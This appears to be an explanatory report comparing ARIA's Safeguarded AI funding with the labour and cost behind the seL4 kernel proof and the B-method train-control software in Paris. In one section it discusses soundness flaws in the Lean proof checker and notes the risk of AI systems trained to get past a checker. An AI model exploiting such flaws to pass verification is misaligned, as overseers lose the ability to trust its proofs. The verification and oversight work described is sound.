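# Public funding for AI verification compared with the effort behind seL4 and the B-method

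## What is being compared, and in what units?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, which is an exact written statement of what the system must or must not do. A computer checks the proof. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues) traces the techniques to the 1960s, when Floyd, Hoare and Dijkstra worked out ways to prove programs correct. Engineers have since applied them to train control, processors, compilers and operating systems, mostly where a fault could kill people or cost a lot of money.

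Governments now fund attempts to provide the same kind of guarantee for artificial intelligence. The best known is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA. It is hard to judge whether such a programme has enough money and time without comparing it to earlier efforts. Two such efforts are the proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel from Australia, and the train-control software that French engineers built with the B-method for the Paris railways.

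### A proof in miniature

Viper Project's *Basic Specifications*, a tutorial for the programming language Go, gives the example of a program that returns the absolute value of a whole number. The program returns −x if the input x is less than zero, and x otherwise. The two parts of its specification are that the result is never negative and that it equals either x or −x.

A tester would try a few inputs, perhaps −5, 0 and 1, and get the right answer each time. For a function this small, they could try all 4.3 billion 32-bit inputs. But a function with two such inputs has about 18 quintillion combinations, which would take more than five centuries to test at a billion a second.

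A proof covers every input together. The program can finish in two places, so the verification tool, Gobra, has to establish two small statements. These are the proof obligations:

- If x < 0, then −x ≥ 0, and −x equals x or −x.
- If x ≥ 0, then x ≥ 0, and x equals x or −x.

The second obligation is trivial, but the first is false on a real computer. A signed 32-bit integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest value has no positive counterpart, and negating it gives the same negative number. Gobra reports the possible overflow, and the programmer repairs the specification by adding a precondition that forbids calling the function with that value. Both obligations now hold, but every other piece of code that calls the function has a new obligation, which is that it never passes the forbidden value. Gobra rejects a call if it can establish only that the argument is negative.

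Gobra proves obligations of this size without help. In larger programs the automatic prover fails on some obligations, and a person has to guide the proof step by step. This interactive proof accounts for much of the labour. Most of the seL4 verification was interactive (Heiser 2026, *seL4*).

Larger systems also need more than a one-line specification. Engineers write an abstract description of what the system should do, then increasingly detailed versions down to the code, and prove at each stage that the new version behaves only as the one before it allows. This is called refinement, and both seL4 and the B-method depend on it.

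### What a checked proof leaves open

A program can be proved correct against a useless specification. The tutorial for Dafny, another language with a built-in verifier, illustrates this with the same absolute-value function. If the specification requires only that the result is zero or more, a program that ignores its input and always returns 0 passes. The seL4 developers warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Extra proofs about the specification can narrow the gap between the two, and the seL4 team has done several, but they cannot close it because, as Heiser points out, what people expect of a system is informal to begin with.

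The mathematical model of the machine can also be wrong. Dafny's integers have no upper or lower limit, so the absolute-value program needs no precondition there. With 32-bit numbers, the same logic has the bug again. A similar bug occurred in a textbook binary search program that the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved correct in print. The program added two positions in a list, and in a very long list the sum overflowed. Bloch (2006) described the bug in *Extra, Extra* after it had gone unnoticed for about two decades.

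For a real system, the list of things taken on trust is longer but still short enough to write down. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code in the version for ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, the correct handling of memory caches, and hardware that works as its makers describe. The proofs do not protect against hardware faults such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, and the proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing.

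The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of code and assumption that the proof left out. This contrast is about the best evidence available for what verification achieves.

The proof checker is itself a program and can contain errors. In July 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used proof-checking system, fixed an error in its kernel, the innermost component, which inspects every proof. A malicious program could have used the error to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, true or false. In September Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a bogus proof that exploited a different flaw. One of Lean's text-handling functions gave a different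 answer when compiled than it did by its logical definition, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The kernel was not at fault in this case. The bogus proof needed an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler, and Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms revealed it.

The seL4 developers consider errors in their own checker much less likely than problems with the hardware and the other assumptions. That seems right for proofs that people write in good faith, since both of the Lean holes took ingenuity to exploit. Their judgement is harder to rely on when the proofs come from AI systems trained to get past a checker.

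### The three efforts

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its developers completed the proof that its code implements its specification in 2009. They have since added proofs about security and about the compiled program that actually runs, which Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists.

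The B-method is a way of writing software and its proof together. *The History and Evolution of B and Event-B*, by Körner, Krings and colleagues, traces it to the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial. Engineers refine an abstract model into a concrete one and translate that into code, with proofs along the way (Lecomte, *The Big Picture*, 2021). The Paris transport operator RATP promoted the method, and the driverless metro line 14, which opened in 1998, was its first major showcase.

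Safeguarded AI started in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The original plan centred on a gatekeeper, a checking system that lets an AI's output take effect only if it comes with a proof or certificate of safety. The programme has since changed direction, which affects the comparison.

### Verifying AI and verifying with AI

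People use the phrase "AI verification" for two different jobs. One is to prove something about an AI system, for instance that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable. The other is to have AI write proofs about ordinary software. A programme can succeed completely at the second without making any progress on the first.

The first job has no close precedent in seL4 or on the Paris metro. A kernel's developers can write down what each operation should do and read the code that does it. A neural network consists of a very large number of learned values, with no comparable code to reason through. Ammann, ARIA's programme director, concedes in *Safeguarded AI* that a conventional proof for a network in charge of a power grid may be impractical. The programme instead proposes using a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is easier to check than to find. The classic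 example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, keeps falling until the system reaches its resting state. If such a function exists, the system must settle there, and one can establish this without calculating every path it might take. Finding the function is hard, so a second network can search for it while a small trusted program checks the result.

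A compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean is an example of the second job. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reproduces one of the main theorems, which states that for any data smaller than a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing gives back the original. (Taken alone, the theorem would also hold for a program that did nothing to the data.) The blogger then set another AI agent to attack the code, having first removed the theorems so that the agent would not know the code had been verified. In more than 105 million trial runs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one bug in an unverified archive reader and another in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on. This is the same pattern as in seL4. The theorems are about the program rather than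 the agents that wrote it, so the result would stand even if those agents were as unpredictable as any other language model.

The gatekeeper falls somewhere between the two. It would check what an AI proposes to do and could ignore how the AI arrived at it. To state what counts as harm, it needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts. The software around an AI is another intermediate case. seL4 has a proved property called integrity, which means that an untrusted program cannot interfere with critical code that the kernel keeps separate from it, provided the engineers have set the system up correctly. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* recommends this separation for old code that cannot realistically be verified. It should work equally well for confining a program with a neural network inside, though it would not improve the network's answers.

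ARIA has moved from the first job towards the second. In a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than the agency expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA now says it aims to use AI to widen what people can model and verify, starting with cybersecurity. Neural controllers are still in scope, so it has not dropped the original aim, but seL4 and the B-method are now much more comparable to the programme than they were in 2024. The effort behind them is a fair guide to how much work it used to take to verify ordinary software, but gives at most a sense of scale for proofs about AI systems themselves.

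### Four choices in the counting

The labour behind a verified system can come out several times larger or smaller depending on what one decides to count.

One choice is whether to count the proof alone or the whole project. Heiser's figure of 11 person-years for the first seL4 proof excludes the reusable frameworks the team built for it, as well as the work of designing and writing the kernel. Proof is harder to separate from development in the B-method, which Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) describe in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* as proving the software while building it. A day spent improving a model to make its proof obligations easier is both programming and proof.

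Tools complicate the comparison further. CLEARSY's *Two decades of industrial exploitation of the B formal method* (2022) puts the development of Atelier B, the main software for the method, at more than 100 person-years. That is roughly one person-year for each of the hundred or more automatic metro lines that have used the tool. Much of the work came after line 14 opened, so it would be wrong to assign all of it to that line, but leaving it out would understate the effort behind the method. The same applies to the large sums that RATP, the national railway SNCF and the research institute INRETS spent on making the method fit for industry, which Valancogne (2012) mentions in *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software*. Most of that money may not appear in the accounts of any single railway.

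The effort also depends on whether a team is doing something for the first time. In New York, engineers used Event-B, a later form of the B-method for whole systems, to verify subway signalling in 2012 and again in 2014. The second project took half the effort because they could reuse their models, according to Lecomte and colleagues. The seL4 proof was the first of its kind, so the effort behind it includes working out how to do it. Verifying a second kernel of similar design ought to take less effort. For AI, the right comparison depends on the job. Verifying another piece of systems software is close to a repeat, while proving that a large neural network behaves safely is research with no finished example to copy.

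A funding figure can refer to money announced, awarded or spent. Funders announce a total budget, then award it in pieces, sometimes for different work from what they first planned, and the recipients spend it over several years. ARIA has already moved money earmarked for training AI models into verification tools, and in May 2026 it still had unallocated funds for applications. The new projects are unfinished, so a careless comparison with the old ones would be between completed work and work that a funder only intends to pay for.

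Last, labour is different from elapsed time. A person-year is the work of one full-time person for one year, so a hundred person-years could mean ten people working for ten years or a hundred people working for one. Dividing a budget by the full cost per person-year, including salary, overheads, equipment and management, gives the amount of labour it can buy, but not a finishing date. Some of the work can be divided, since different people can prove different obligations at the same time. Other parts must be done in order, because code cannot be proved against a specification until someone has written it, however many staff are added.

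## What did the seL4 proof take, and who paid for it?

The seL4 team spent about 23 person-years designing the kernel, writing it and proving that its C code implements the specification. Further proofs brought the total to about 31 person-years by 2014. Most of the team worked at National ICT Australia (NICTA), a research institute funded by the Australian government. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) is the authoritative account and lists the effort task by task.

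### The effort, task by task

The table combines their list with line counts from Klein (2009), the team's paper announcing the proof. The "design proof" and the "code proof" are the two refinement steps from the abstract specification to the C program.

| Task | Person-years | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel prototype in Haskell, with design and testing | 2.0 | 5,700 lines |
| Kernel in C | 0.2 | 8,700 lines |
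| Proof frameworks, tools and libraries | 9 | |
| Abstract specification | 0.3 | 4,900 lines |
| Design specification | 0.2 | 13,000 lines |
| Design proof | 8 | 110,000 lines |
| Code proof | 3 | 55,000 lines |
| **Kernel and first proof** | **22.7** | |
| Proof of a faster route for messages | 0.4 | |
| Access control (integrity) | 0.6 | under 30,000 lines |
| Information flow (confidentiality) | 3.4 | under 30,000 lines |
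| Compiled program | 2 | |
| Model of how access rights are distributed | 2 | |
| **Everything listed by 2014** | **about 31** | |

The 22.7 figure is approximate. The team worked out each contributor's effort week by week for most of the later proofs, but Klein and colleagues call the entries for the kernel and the first proof rough, conservative estimates. The list also has no entry for a separate analysis of the kernel's worst-case running time, or for keeping the proofs up to date.

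Writing the kernel itself took little effort. The developers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language close enough to mathematics that a program could translate the prototype into a design specification in Isabelle/HOL, the team's proof assistant. They then rewrote the prototype by hand in C, because Haskell needs a large support program that would have been slow and hard to verify. The first C version took three weeks.

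The design proof took almost three times as long as the code proof, mainly because of invariants, which are statements that hold before and after every kernel operation. Deleting an object shows why seL4 needs them. Before the kernel reuses a region of memory, it must make sure that nothing still refers to an object there. Searching all of memory would be slow, so seL4 checks a single pointer in a tree that records which capabilities (tokens that grant access) derive from which others. If the region's capability has no descendants, the kernel treats the memory as free.

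This shortcut is safe only if several invariants hold. Every object in use must have a capability somewhere, and any capability for an object inside the region must be a descendant of the region's own capability. A region whose capability has no descendants therefore contains no object in use. The team had to prove that every kernel operation preserves these invariants, including those unrelated to deletion. The original proof has more than 150 invariants. According to Klein and colleagues, the invariants took up 80% of the effort on the design proof, which works out at more than six person-years. An attempt to verify a Unix kernel at UCLA in the late 1970s ran into the same difficulty. That team used five person-years on 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs.

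Some of this labour replaced debugging that an ordinary project would have done later. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code before the code proof began, and the proof revealed another 144. In the slides *8,700 LoC 1 Microkernel 0 Bugs*, Heiser (2009) counts roughly 150 more in the design and 150 in the specification.

The later proofs took much less effort because the team could work mostly on the abstract specification. Refinement guarantees that many properties of the specification, including integrity, also hold for the code. The integrity proof took 7.4 person-months, and the team estimates that proving it directly on the C code would have taken ten times as long.

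Confidentiality is harder to carry over from the specification to the code. The abstract specification allowed the scheduler to pick any program that was ready to run, so code could satisfy the specification and still leak a program's secret data by basing that choice on it. The team therefore had to remove such choices from the specification and repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. The confidentiality proof took another 20.4 person-months, and a change to the scheduler took about two more.

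Two people from different institutions worked part-time over 20 months on the proof for the compiled program. Their method uses automatic provers for most of the individual comparisons between the C code and the machine code, and it removed the need to trust the compiler.

### Why the quoted totals differ

The figures of 11, 12, 20 and 25 person-years for seL4 cover different sets of tasks.

- 11 is the design proof and the code proof.
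- 12 is the figure for "kernel verification" in Heiser's slides. It probably includes the half person-year for the two specifications, rounded up.
- 20 adds the nine person-years for frameworks, tools and libraries.
- 25 covers the whole project, including the kernel. As Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, explains, it also includes exploratory work and models that the team never used in the final proof.

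The largest figure has caused some confusion. A 2012 article reported that verified development costs 25 times as much as development with no testing. Toby Murray (2015), a member of the team, understood how someone might reach that conclusion from the figure of 25 person-years cited at the time, but he recommended using the 2014 paper instead.

In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (April 2025), Heiser calls another common summary, that seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, "quite incorrect". The seL4 proof itself took 11 person-years and 165,000 handwritten lines. The larger numbers include reusable libraries and automatically generated proofs. The team had helped spread the error, since Heiser's own 2009 slides and Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* both describe all 200,000 lines as handwritten.

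The corrected figures come to 15,000 lines of proof per person-year, or nearly 70 per working day. They are the right figures for estimating the effort to verify a kernel when good tools already exist. But somebody had to pay for those tools, and a programme without suitable ones will have to do the same. For such a programme, the 20 person-years are a better guide, or 22.7 if it also has to write the software.

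### From 2004 to 2014

seL4's *History* dates the project to 2004, when Heiser and Kevin Elphinstone, who had been experimenting with microkernel designs, teamed up with Gerwin Klein to build one they could verify. The records of the pilot project begin in November of that year. The main design and proof work ran from April 2005 to July 2009, so 22.7 person-years comes to an average of five or six full-time people. Heiser's slides name 23 past and present members, many of whom must have been part-time or stayed for only part of the project.

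The kernel developers and the verifiers did much of their work in parallel. While the developers built a first prototype without interrupts, the verifiers wrote the frameworks and libraries. The verifiers then started the design proof for this limited version while the developers finished the design and wrote the C code. In the last phase, the team extended the design proof to the full kernel and did the code proof.

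To divide up the proof, the team first stated hundreds of theorems without proving them. Isabelle lets users write "sorry" in place of a proof, so different people could fill in the gaps in parallel. The number of remaining sorries was a rough measure of progress, although it went up whenever someone discovered another property that needed proving. It reached zero on 29 July 2009.

The team spent the next few years on security. Work on the integrity proof surged in February 2011, before a conference deadline. The confidentiality proof was largely complete by November 2011, except for the parts of the kernel where the specification left choices open. Removing those choices took most of the following year, and the team finished the proof in November 2012. The full account appeared in February 2014, and the code and proofs became open source that July.

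### The cost per line

Two cost figures for seL4 are in common use, about $700 and less than $400 per line of code. In their 2014 paper, Klein and colleagues calculate $362 per line for all 22.7 person-years, including the tools. Heiser cites this paper as his basis in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), but he gives the usual explanation that the lower figure leaves out one-off spending on tools.

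Multiplying each price by 8,700 lines and dividing by the labour gives the cost of a person-year that it implies:

| Source | Labour counted | Cost per line | Implied cost per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein | 25 person-years, everything | about $700 | $244,000 |
| Klein | 12 person-years, kernel proof | under $350 | up to $254,000 |
| Klein and colleagues | 22.7 person-years, kernel and first proof | $362 | $139,000 |
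| Klein and colleagues | 8 person-years, estimated repeat | $127 | $138,000 |

Most of the gap between $700 and $362 therefore comes from the price of labour, since the amount of labour differs by only a tenth. The higher rate may include overheads, while the lower one may be closer to salaries alone. Student pay could also have lowered the average, as at least three members of the team wrote doctoral theses on related work at the University of New South Wales.

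At the higher rate, the kernel and first proof would cost about $5.5 million, or $635 per line. Heiser puts the total at $6 million in his slides. That figure is safer to compare with a modern research budget, which must cover overheads as well as salaries.

### Was it cheaper than certification?

The team has long argued that its proof cost less than the established way of gaining high assurance, which is evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products. The standard has seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. At the upper levels, developers must supply formal or semi-formal models of the design, but even EAL7 does not require a formal proof connecting the design to the code.

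The first published comparison of seL4's cost with that of EAL6 certification overstated the certification cost tenfold. Klein's 2009 paper put certification at $10,000 per line, or $87 million for seL4, and Heiser's slides compared this with the project's $6 million. Klein and colleagues later corrected the price to $1,000 per line and called the original an "embarrassing typo". At the corrected price, certification would cost $8.7 million, which is less than one and a half times the project's cost rather than more than fourteen times.

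The $1,000 figure is itself weak evidence. Klein took it from Hart (2004), *SDR Security Threats in an Open Source World*. Hart worked for Green Hills Software, which made the INTEGRITY operating system, and was arguing against using Linux in critical radios. Hart gives the figure in a single sentence, which puts the costs of "such validations" at close to $1,000 per line. The sentence refers to INTEGRITY's approval under flight-safety standards and to a Common Criteria certification that was still under way. Hart could not have known the final cost, because that certification was not granted until 2008. Ganssle (2008), in *Integrity at EAL6+*, reports that it took three years and that the US National Security Agency spent two years trying to break into the system.

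Later writers also gave the figure a wider meaning. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* by Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), a white paper from NICTA and the defence contractor General Dynamics, uses it for the cost of designing, implementing and certifying a system, while Hart mentions only validation. If Hart's narrower meaning is right, a complete system would have cost more than $1,000 per line, which would make the comparison more favourable to seL4.

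The money also buys different things. The seL4 team got a proof that extends down to the code, which is stronger technical evidence than EAL6 requires. It did not get a certificate, and its costs don't include outside evaluators or a two-year penetration test. Klein admits that the comparison is "not entirely fair", partly because the Common Criteria mostly concern security and the 2009 proof was about functional correctness. Including the later proofs makes the comparison fairer, but all 31 person-years then come to about $870 per line at the higher labour rate.

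On this evidence, seL4 cost about as much as a high-level certification, or somewhat less, and gave a better guarantee about the code. The claim that it was much cheaper depends on the lower labour rate and a single remark by a vendor. Klein (2017) still maintained that verification was cheaper than full high-assurance certification, but conceded that it was expensive and hard to scale. Part of the market for such certificates has since disappeared. According to Heiser's *Verification and seL4* (2021), the National Security Agency stopped certifying products at EAL5 and above after concluding that its requirements for this kind of kernel were infeasible on commodity hardware.

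### What a second kernel would take

Klein and colleagues estimate that verifying a similar new kernel would take six person-years, or eight including the kernel's development. Klein's earlier paper gives a more cautious estimate of "10, maybe 8", at around $230 per line. The Trustworthy Systems page gives a figure of less than 10 person-years for everything from design to proof. Potts and colleagues estimate that repeating the work would cost half as much as the original, or about $200 per line.

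All of these figures are forecasts by the team, who assumed that the frameworks and libraries already existed. Klein also assumed that the same people would do the work. A group new to Isabelle would probably need longer. Heiser has since become less optimistic. In his 2025 post, he does not expect anyone to verify a truly seL4-like system at significantly lower cost soon, because the parts of such a kernel depend on one another too much to verify separately. He was comparing methods in which people or conventional automatic provers do the work.

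The forecast is also the basis for a well-known claim that verified software takes only about twice as much work as ordinary software. Klein and colleagues compare the eight person-years forecast for a repeat with four for a conventional kernel of the same size, a figure from a program that estimates effort from the number of lines of code. The actual 22.7 person-years were between five and six times the four-person-year estimate. The first verified kernel took nearly four times as much work as Pistachio, another research kernel, which took about six person-years without any proof.

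### Who paid

The Australian public paid for most of the original proof. According to the 2009 paper, the Department of Broadband, Communications and the Digital Economy and the Australian Research Council funded NICTA through a programme for centres of excellence in computing. The University of New South Wales contributed researchers and doctoral students. Some team members also had ties to Open Kernel Labs, a company that grew out of the group's earlier work, where Heiser was chief technology officer.

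The acknowledgements of the 2009 paper list no American defence funding, but Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* credits the US Air Force Research Laboratory with part of the funding. Klein's paper is largely about using seL4 to build secure systems from untrusted parts, so the grant probably had little to do with the original proof. DARPA, the US defence research agency, later paid for work on seL4 in autonomous vehicles, including through its HACMS programme.

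The team's papers name these funders but not the amounts they gave, so the project's share of NICTA's budget is unknown. Heiser's figure of $6 million works out to about $1.4 million a year over the main period of design and proof.

### What the money did not cover

In 2009 the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It did not cover the compiler. It also did not cover the start-up code, the assembly code (600 lines at the time) or the hardware, and it still doesn't. It applied only to one type of single-core ARM processor. Klein's 2009 paper describes the omissions as a choice made to get the most from limited resources. For example, the team had verified a design for the start-up code in an earlier version of the kernel but did not carry that work through to the final version.

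The proof about the compiled program has since removed the compiler from that list. Trustworthy Systems' *L4.Verified* also reports proofs for more kinds of hardware, including Intel's 64-bit processors.

Progress on multicore processors has been slower. When several cores run the kernel at once, one can change data while another is using it, so an invariant that holds at the start of an operation may fail halfway through. The original team avoided most of this by using a single core and switching off interrupts during nearly all kernel operations. By 2014 a researcher had formally extended large parts of the correctness proof to an experimental multicore version. *Adapting to demand* (Brecknell, 2020) still listed multicore and timing leaks as research challenges eleven years after the first proof. No full proof of a multicore kernel appears to have followed.

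## What did the B-method railway systems take, and who paid for them?

Klein and colleagues listed the work on seL4 task by task. Nobody seems to have published a similar account of the French railway systems, so estimates of the effort have to rely on surveys, slides and recollections. For SACEM, the train protection system on which the B-method took shape, the makers reported a total of 315,000 hours, of which about 120,000 went on formal methods. For Météor, the control system of the driverless line 14, the usual figure of 7.1 person-months covers only the lemmas that people had to prove interactively. Public transport operators paid for much of the work, mostly by buying train-control systems.

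### SACEM, 1978 to 1989

Line A of the RER, the regional express network, was the most overloaded line in Paris. Conventional signals kept its trains two and a half minutes apart. Cutting the interval to two minutes would allow up to 30 trains an hour instead of 24 and spare the city the cost of another line. RATP and the national railway SNCF therefore ordered a system that compares each train's speed and position with a safe limit and brakes if the driver exceeds it. It was the first French railway system in which software had a safety-critical role.

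*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) gives the fullest account, based on interviews with the makers and RATP in April 1992. The idea dates from 1978, and serious work began in early 1982. A consortium of three companies, led by the one that became GEC Alsthom, finished a prototype in 1985. RATP spent about 18 months checking the commercial version, which entered service in August 1988 with trains still running at the old interval. Trains began running two minutes apart in May 1989. Valancogne puts the actual gain in capacity at almost 20%, compared with the 25% that the shorter interval allows.

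Pierre Chapront, an engineer at GEC Alsthom, worried that nobody could test so much new software exhaustively. Around 1980, he came across Hoare's method of proving programs in the literature. For each procedure, the engineers wrote by hand a precondition and an assertion about the result. For a procedure that looks up a speed limit, the precondition might be that the train's position is correct to within a margin, and the assertion might be that the limit it returns is no higher than the lowest limit anywhere within that margin.

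The team proved 132 procedures in this way, 111 for the trains and 21 for the track. They found bugs, some of them safety-critical, but described the method as very cumbersome. Each procedure satisfied its own assertions, but nobody had shown that all the assertions together described a safe railway.

RATP asked for a second check to "validate the validation". A team of ten, some of them from RATP and SNCF, wrote a new top-level specification and refined it downwards. They also generalised the existing assertions upwards until the two met. They worked without software tools and found 15 to 20 differences. Bonvoisin's *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* describes these as about 20 unsafe scenarios, which the engineers corrected before the service began.

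### Do the SACEM figures agree?

The prototype took 170,000 hours and the commercial system another 145,000. These totals probably include hardware, since all of SACEM's hardware was new as well. Craigen and colleagues also give the division of the validation effort:

| Activity | Share of validation effort |
|---|---|
| Formal proof | 32.4% |
| Respecification | 21.6% |
| Functional testing | 25.9% |
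| Module testing | 20.1% |

Proof and respecification together made up 54% of the validation effort. The survey separately reports 120,000 hours for formal methods, and GEC Alsthom told the interviewers that verification and validation cost one and a half times as much as design. If design and validation account for all 315,000 hours, then validation took 189,000 hours and its formal part, at 54%, took 102,000, reasonably close to the survey's figure. Another figure for validation, about 100 person-years, is roughly 160,000 to 180,000 hours. The numbers are roughly consistent, but nobody has published the itemised record. GEC Alsthom showed the interviewers a digest of it and asked them to keep the details confidential.

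The size of the program is a bigger problem. Craigen and colleagues report 15,000 lines of code, of which about 9,000 were safety-critical and verified, while Bonvoisin gives more than 60,000. One of them may have counted data, comments or several versions, but neither source explains its figure. The 9,000-line figure is the better basis for estimating effort per line, because it covers only the verified code and comes from people who had recently finished the project. That works out to about 13 hours of formal work per line.

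Even then, the proof did not reach all the way up to the overall requirements. The engineers limited it to the main functions.

GEC Alsthom later used B in two smaller systems. KVS, a redesigned speed-control system for SNCF, took around 30,000 hours, not counting the hardware, and the company gave up part of the proof to meet its deadlines. For the Calcutta metro, engineers specified, refined and proved all the software in B between the end of 1990 and the end of 1991.

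### Météor and its tools

Line 14, the next large system, needed better tools. In 1989, Alstom, RATP and SNCF began the first joint project to develop tools and train engineers, according to Leuschel (2021) in *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry*. Matra Transport, now part of Siemens, won the contract for the line in 1992. A four-year programme to prepare the method for industrial use turned Alsthom's in-house tool into Atelier B. The line opened in October 1998, six years after the contract and nine after the tool project began.

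The safety software consists of about 115,000 lines of B, which a translator turned into 86,000 lines of Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems. Some later accounts give 150,000 lines of Ada. Boulanger and Gallardo (2000) explain in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* that the larger number includes data as well as code. They count 1,150 B components across three kinds of computer, which control sections of track, the whole line and individual trains.

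Proving the software correct meant proving 27,800 lemmas, about one for every three lines of Ada. The number is so high because a few lines of code can produce several lemmas, most of them tedious. For example, suppose the abstract model has a set of occupied track blocks, and the code stores it as a table with a true or false entry for each block. Whenever an operation changes the table, the engineers have to prove that the true entries still match the set and that the operation never looks up a block outside the table.

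According to Lecomte and colleagues, nobody found a bug in the software after the proof was complete, in testing or in service. The software was still at version 1.0 in 2009. This record applies to the software as specified, and a specification can itself be wrong. Lecomte mentions another metro autopilot that could not stop a train at a platform for that reason.

### How much work did the automatic prover save?

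During the tool programme, the share of lemmas the prover could prove automatically rose from 35% to 80%. By the end of the project, only 2,254 lemmas (8.1%) had needed an interactive proof. The table shows how much manual proof work each level of automation would leave for line 14 if a person proves 15 lemmas a day and works 21 days a month.

| Proved without a person | Lemmas left | Person-months of interactive proof |
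|---|---|---|
| 35% | 18,070 | 57 |
| 80% | 5,560 | 18 |
| 91.9% | 2,254 | 7 |

By this estimate, the better prover saved about 40 person-months on one project, and the last improvement saved about ten more. The first figure is probably too high, because a weak prover leaves many easy lemmas for people, who would prove more than 15 of them a day.

Lecomte explains the improvement in an article for FACS FACTS (2026), the newsletter of a British specialist group on formal methods. Engineers from several companies tested proof mechanisms on real projects with 3,000 lemmas in total. They kept 35 mechanisms, chosen by the share of lemmas proved and the difficulty of those that remained. Users could also add their own mathematical rules, or save a successful proof and have the tool try it on similar lemmas. These additions probably account for the rise from 80% to 92%.

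The engineers had tuned the prover to Matra's models, so they could not promise the same performance on other software. General progress was slow after 1998. Lecomte and colleagues (2020) describe a typical train-protection program with 23,000 lemmas, of which the prover handled 83%. That left about 3,900, more than it left on line 14. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) still listed two provers from the 1990s as the ones supplied with the tool, and called proof a substantial part of the development cost.

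### What the 7.1 person-months leave out

Abrial's much-quoted figure of 7.1 person-months was calculated rather than taken from a record of hours worked. At an assumed rate of 15 a day, 2,254 lemmas take about 150 working days, or just under 7.2 months of 21 working days each. At five lemmas a day, the total would be more than 21 months.

The calculation of 7.1 person-months starts from a finished model whose lemmas are all true. It leaves out the engineers' work to understand the requirements and do all the modelling and refinement. A failed proof often means that the model is wrong, and the calculation also leaves out the work of correcting it and generating the lemmas again.

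Atelier B's automatic prover relied on more than 2,700 mathematical rules, and a false rule could have let it "prove" a false lemma. Checking the rules was a separate project. Abrial wrote a second prover to test them, and a first attempt in 1995 covered 1,535 rules and found 59 false. The team corrected 55 and removed the other four.

When the second prover could not handle a rule, someone wrote out a proof by hand on a form. About ten people from five companies reviewed each form and sent it back until they had no more objections. Another company then judged whether the proofs were convincing. This work took much longer than the five years Lecomte gives for developing the Météor version of the tool. The developers have corrected a few tens of rules since 1998, but Lecomte reports that none of the errors in those rules led the tool to accept a false safety-related lemma.

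RATP also did its own second validation, using different methods from Matra's. Boulanger and Gallardo's team modelled each safety function and listed the properties it had to satisfy, for example that no train overruns the point where it must stop. They generated tests from the models and ran them on a bench with the real computers and a simulated railway. According to Lecomte, RATP ended up with almost more people checking the process and documents than the contractor had engineers producing software. Even a complete account of Matra's hours would therefore leave out a large part of the labour.

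### The Roissy shuttle

The driverless shuttle at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport opened in April 2007. Its software was larger than line 14's but needed less interactive proof.

| | Météor | Roissy |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Lemmas | 27,800 | 43,600 |
| Proved interactively | 2,254 (8.1%) | about 1,400 (3%) |
| Person-months of interactive proof | 7.1 | 4.6 |

The figure of 4.6 person-months appears to be based on the same assumed rate as the 7.1, since 3.3% of 43,600 lemmas at 15 a day takes 4.6 person-months.

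The project slides, *Using B as a High Level Programming Language* (2021), show where the improvement came from. The prover's fastest setting proved 89% of the lemmas, and a more thorough setting proved another 3%. The engineers then wrote 61 generic proofs that covered 2,000 more. Another 1,400 lemmas needed individual attention, but many were alike, so 745 proofs were enough for all of them. The team also had to validate 290 additional rules and validated only 20 of them entirely by hand.

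The slides also break down the effort by task, and nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown for line 14. The abstract model took 55% of the effort, a third of which went on reading documents and getting answers to questions about them. The concrete model took 24%, and management, preparation and finishing took the rest. Proof made up 29% of the work on the abstract model and 46% of the work on the concrete one, which together come to about 27% of the whole project.

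If the 4.6 person-months were all of the proof work, these shares would imply that the whole project took only 17 person-months. That seems far too little for 158,000 lines of safety-critical code, even though Siemens had a tool that generated much of the refinement semi-automatically. The engineers probably spent most of their proof time on tasks that the figure leaves out, such as finding out why a lemma had failed and writing rules.

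The size of the Roissy software is also uncertain. ClearSy's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* gives 186,440 lines of safety-critical Ada and 62,056 proofs for the software that controls sections of the line. It also gives totals for a second computer. ClearSy notes that its count of B lines includes comments, but this cannot explain the extra proofs, so the two sources may describe different versions of the software.

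### Public customers as funders

Public funding for seL4 went to a research institute, while in Paris most of it seems to have gone through contracts for train-control systems. RATP and SNCF bought SACEM mainly to increase traffic on the line. They also paid for verification because RATP had to convince itself and a national safety commission that the software would not cause a collision.

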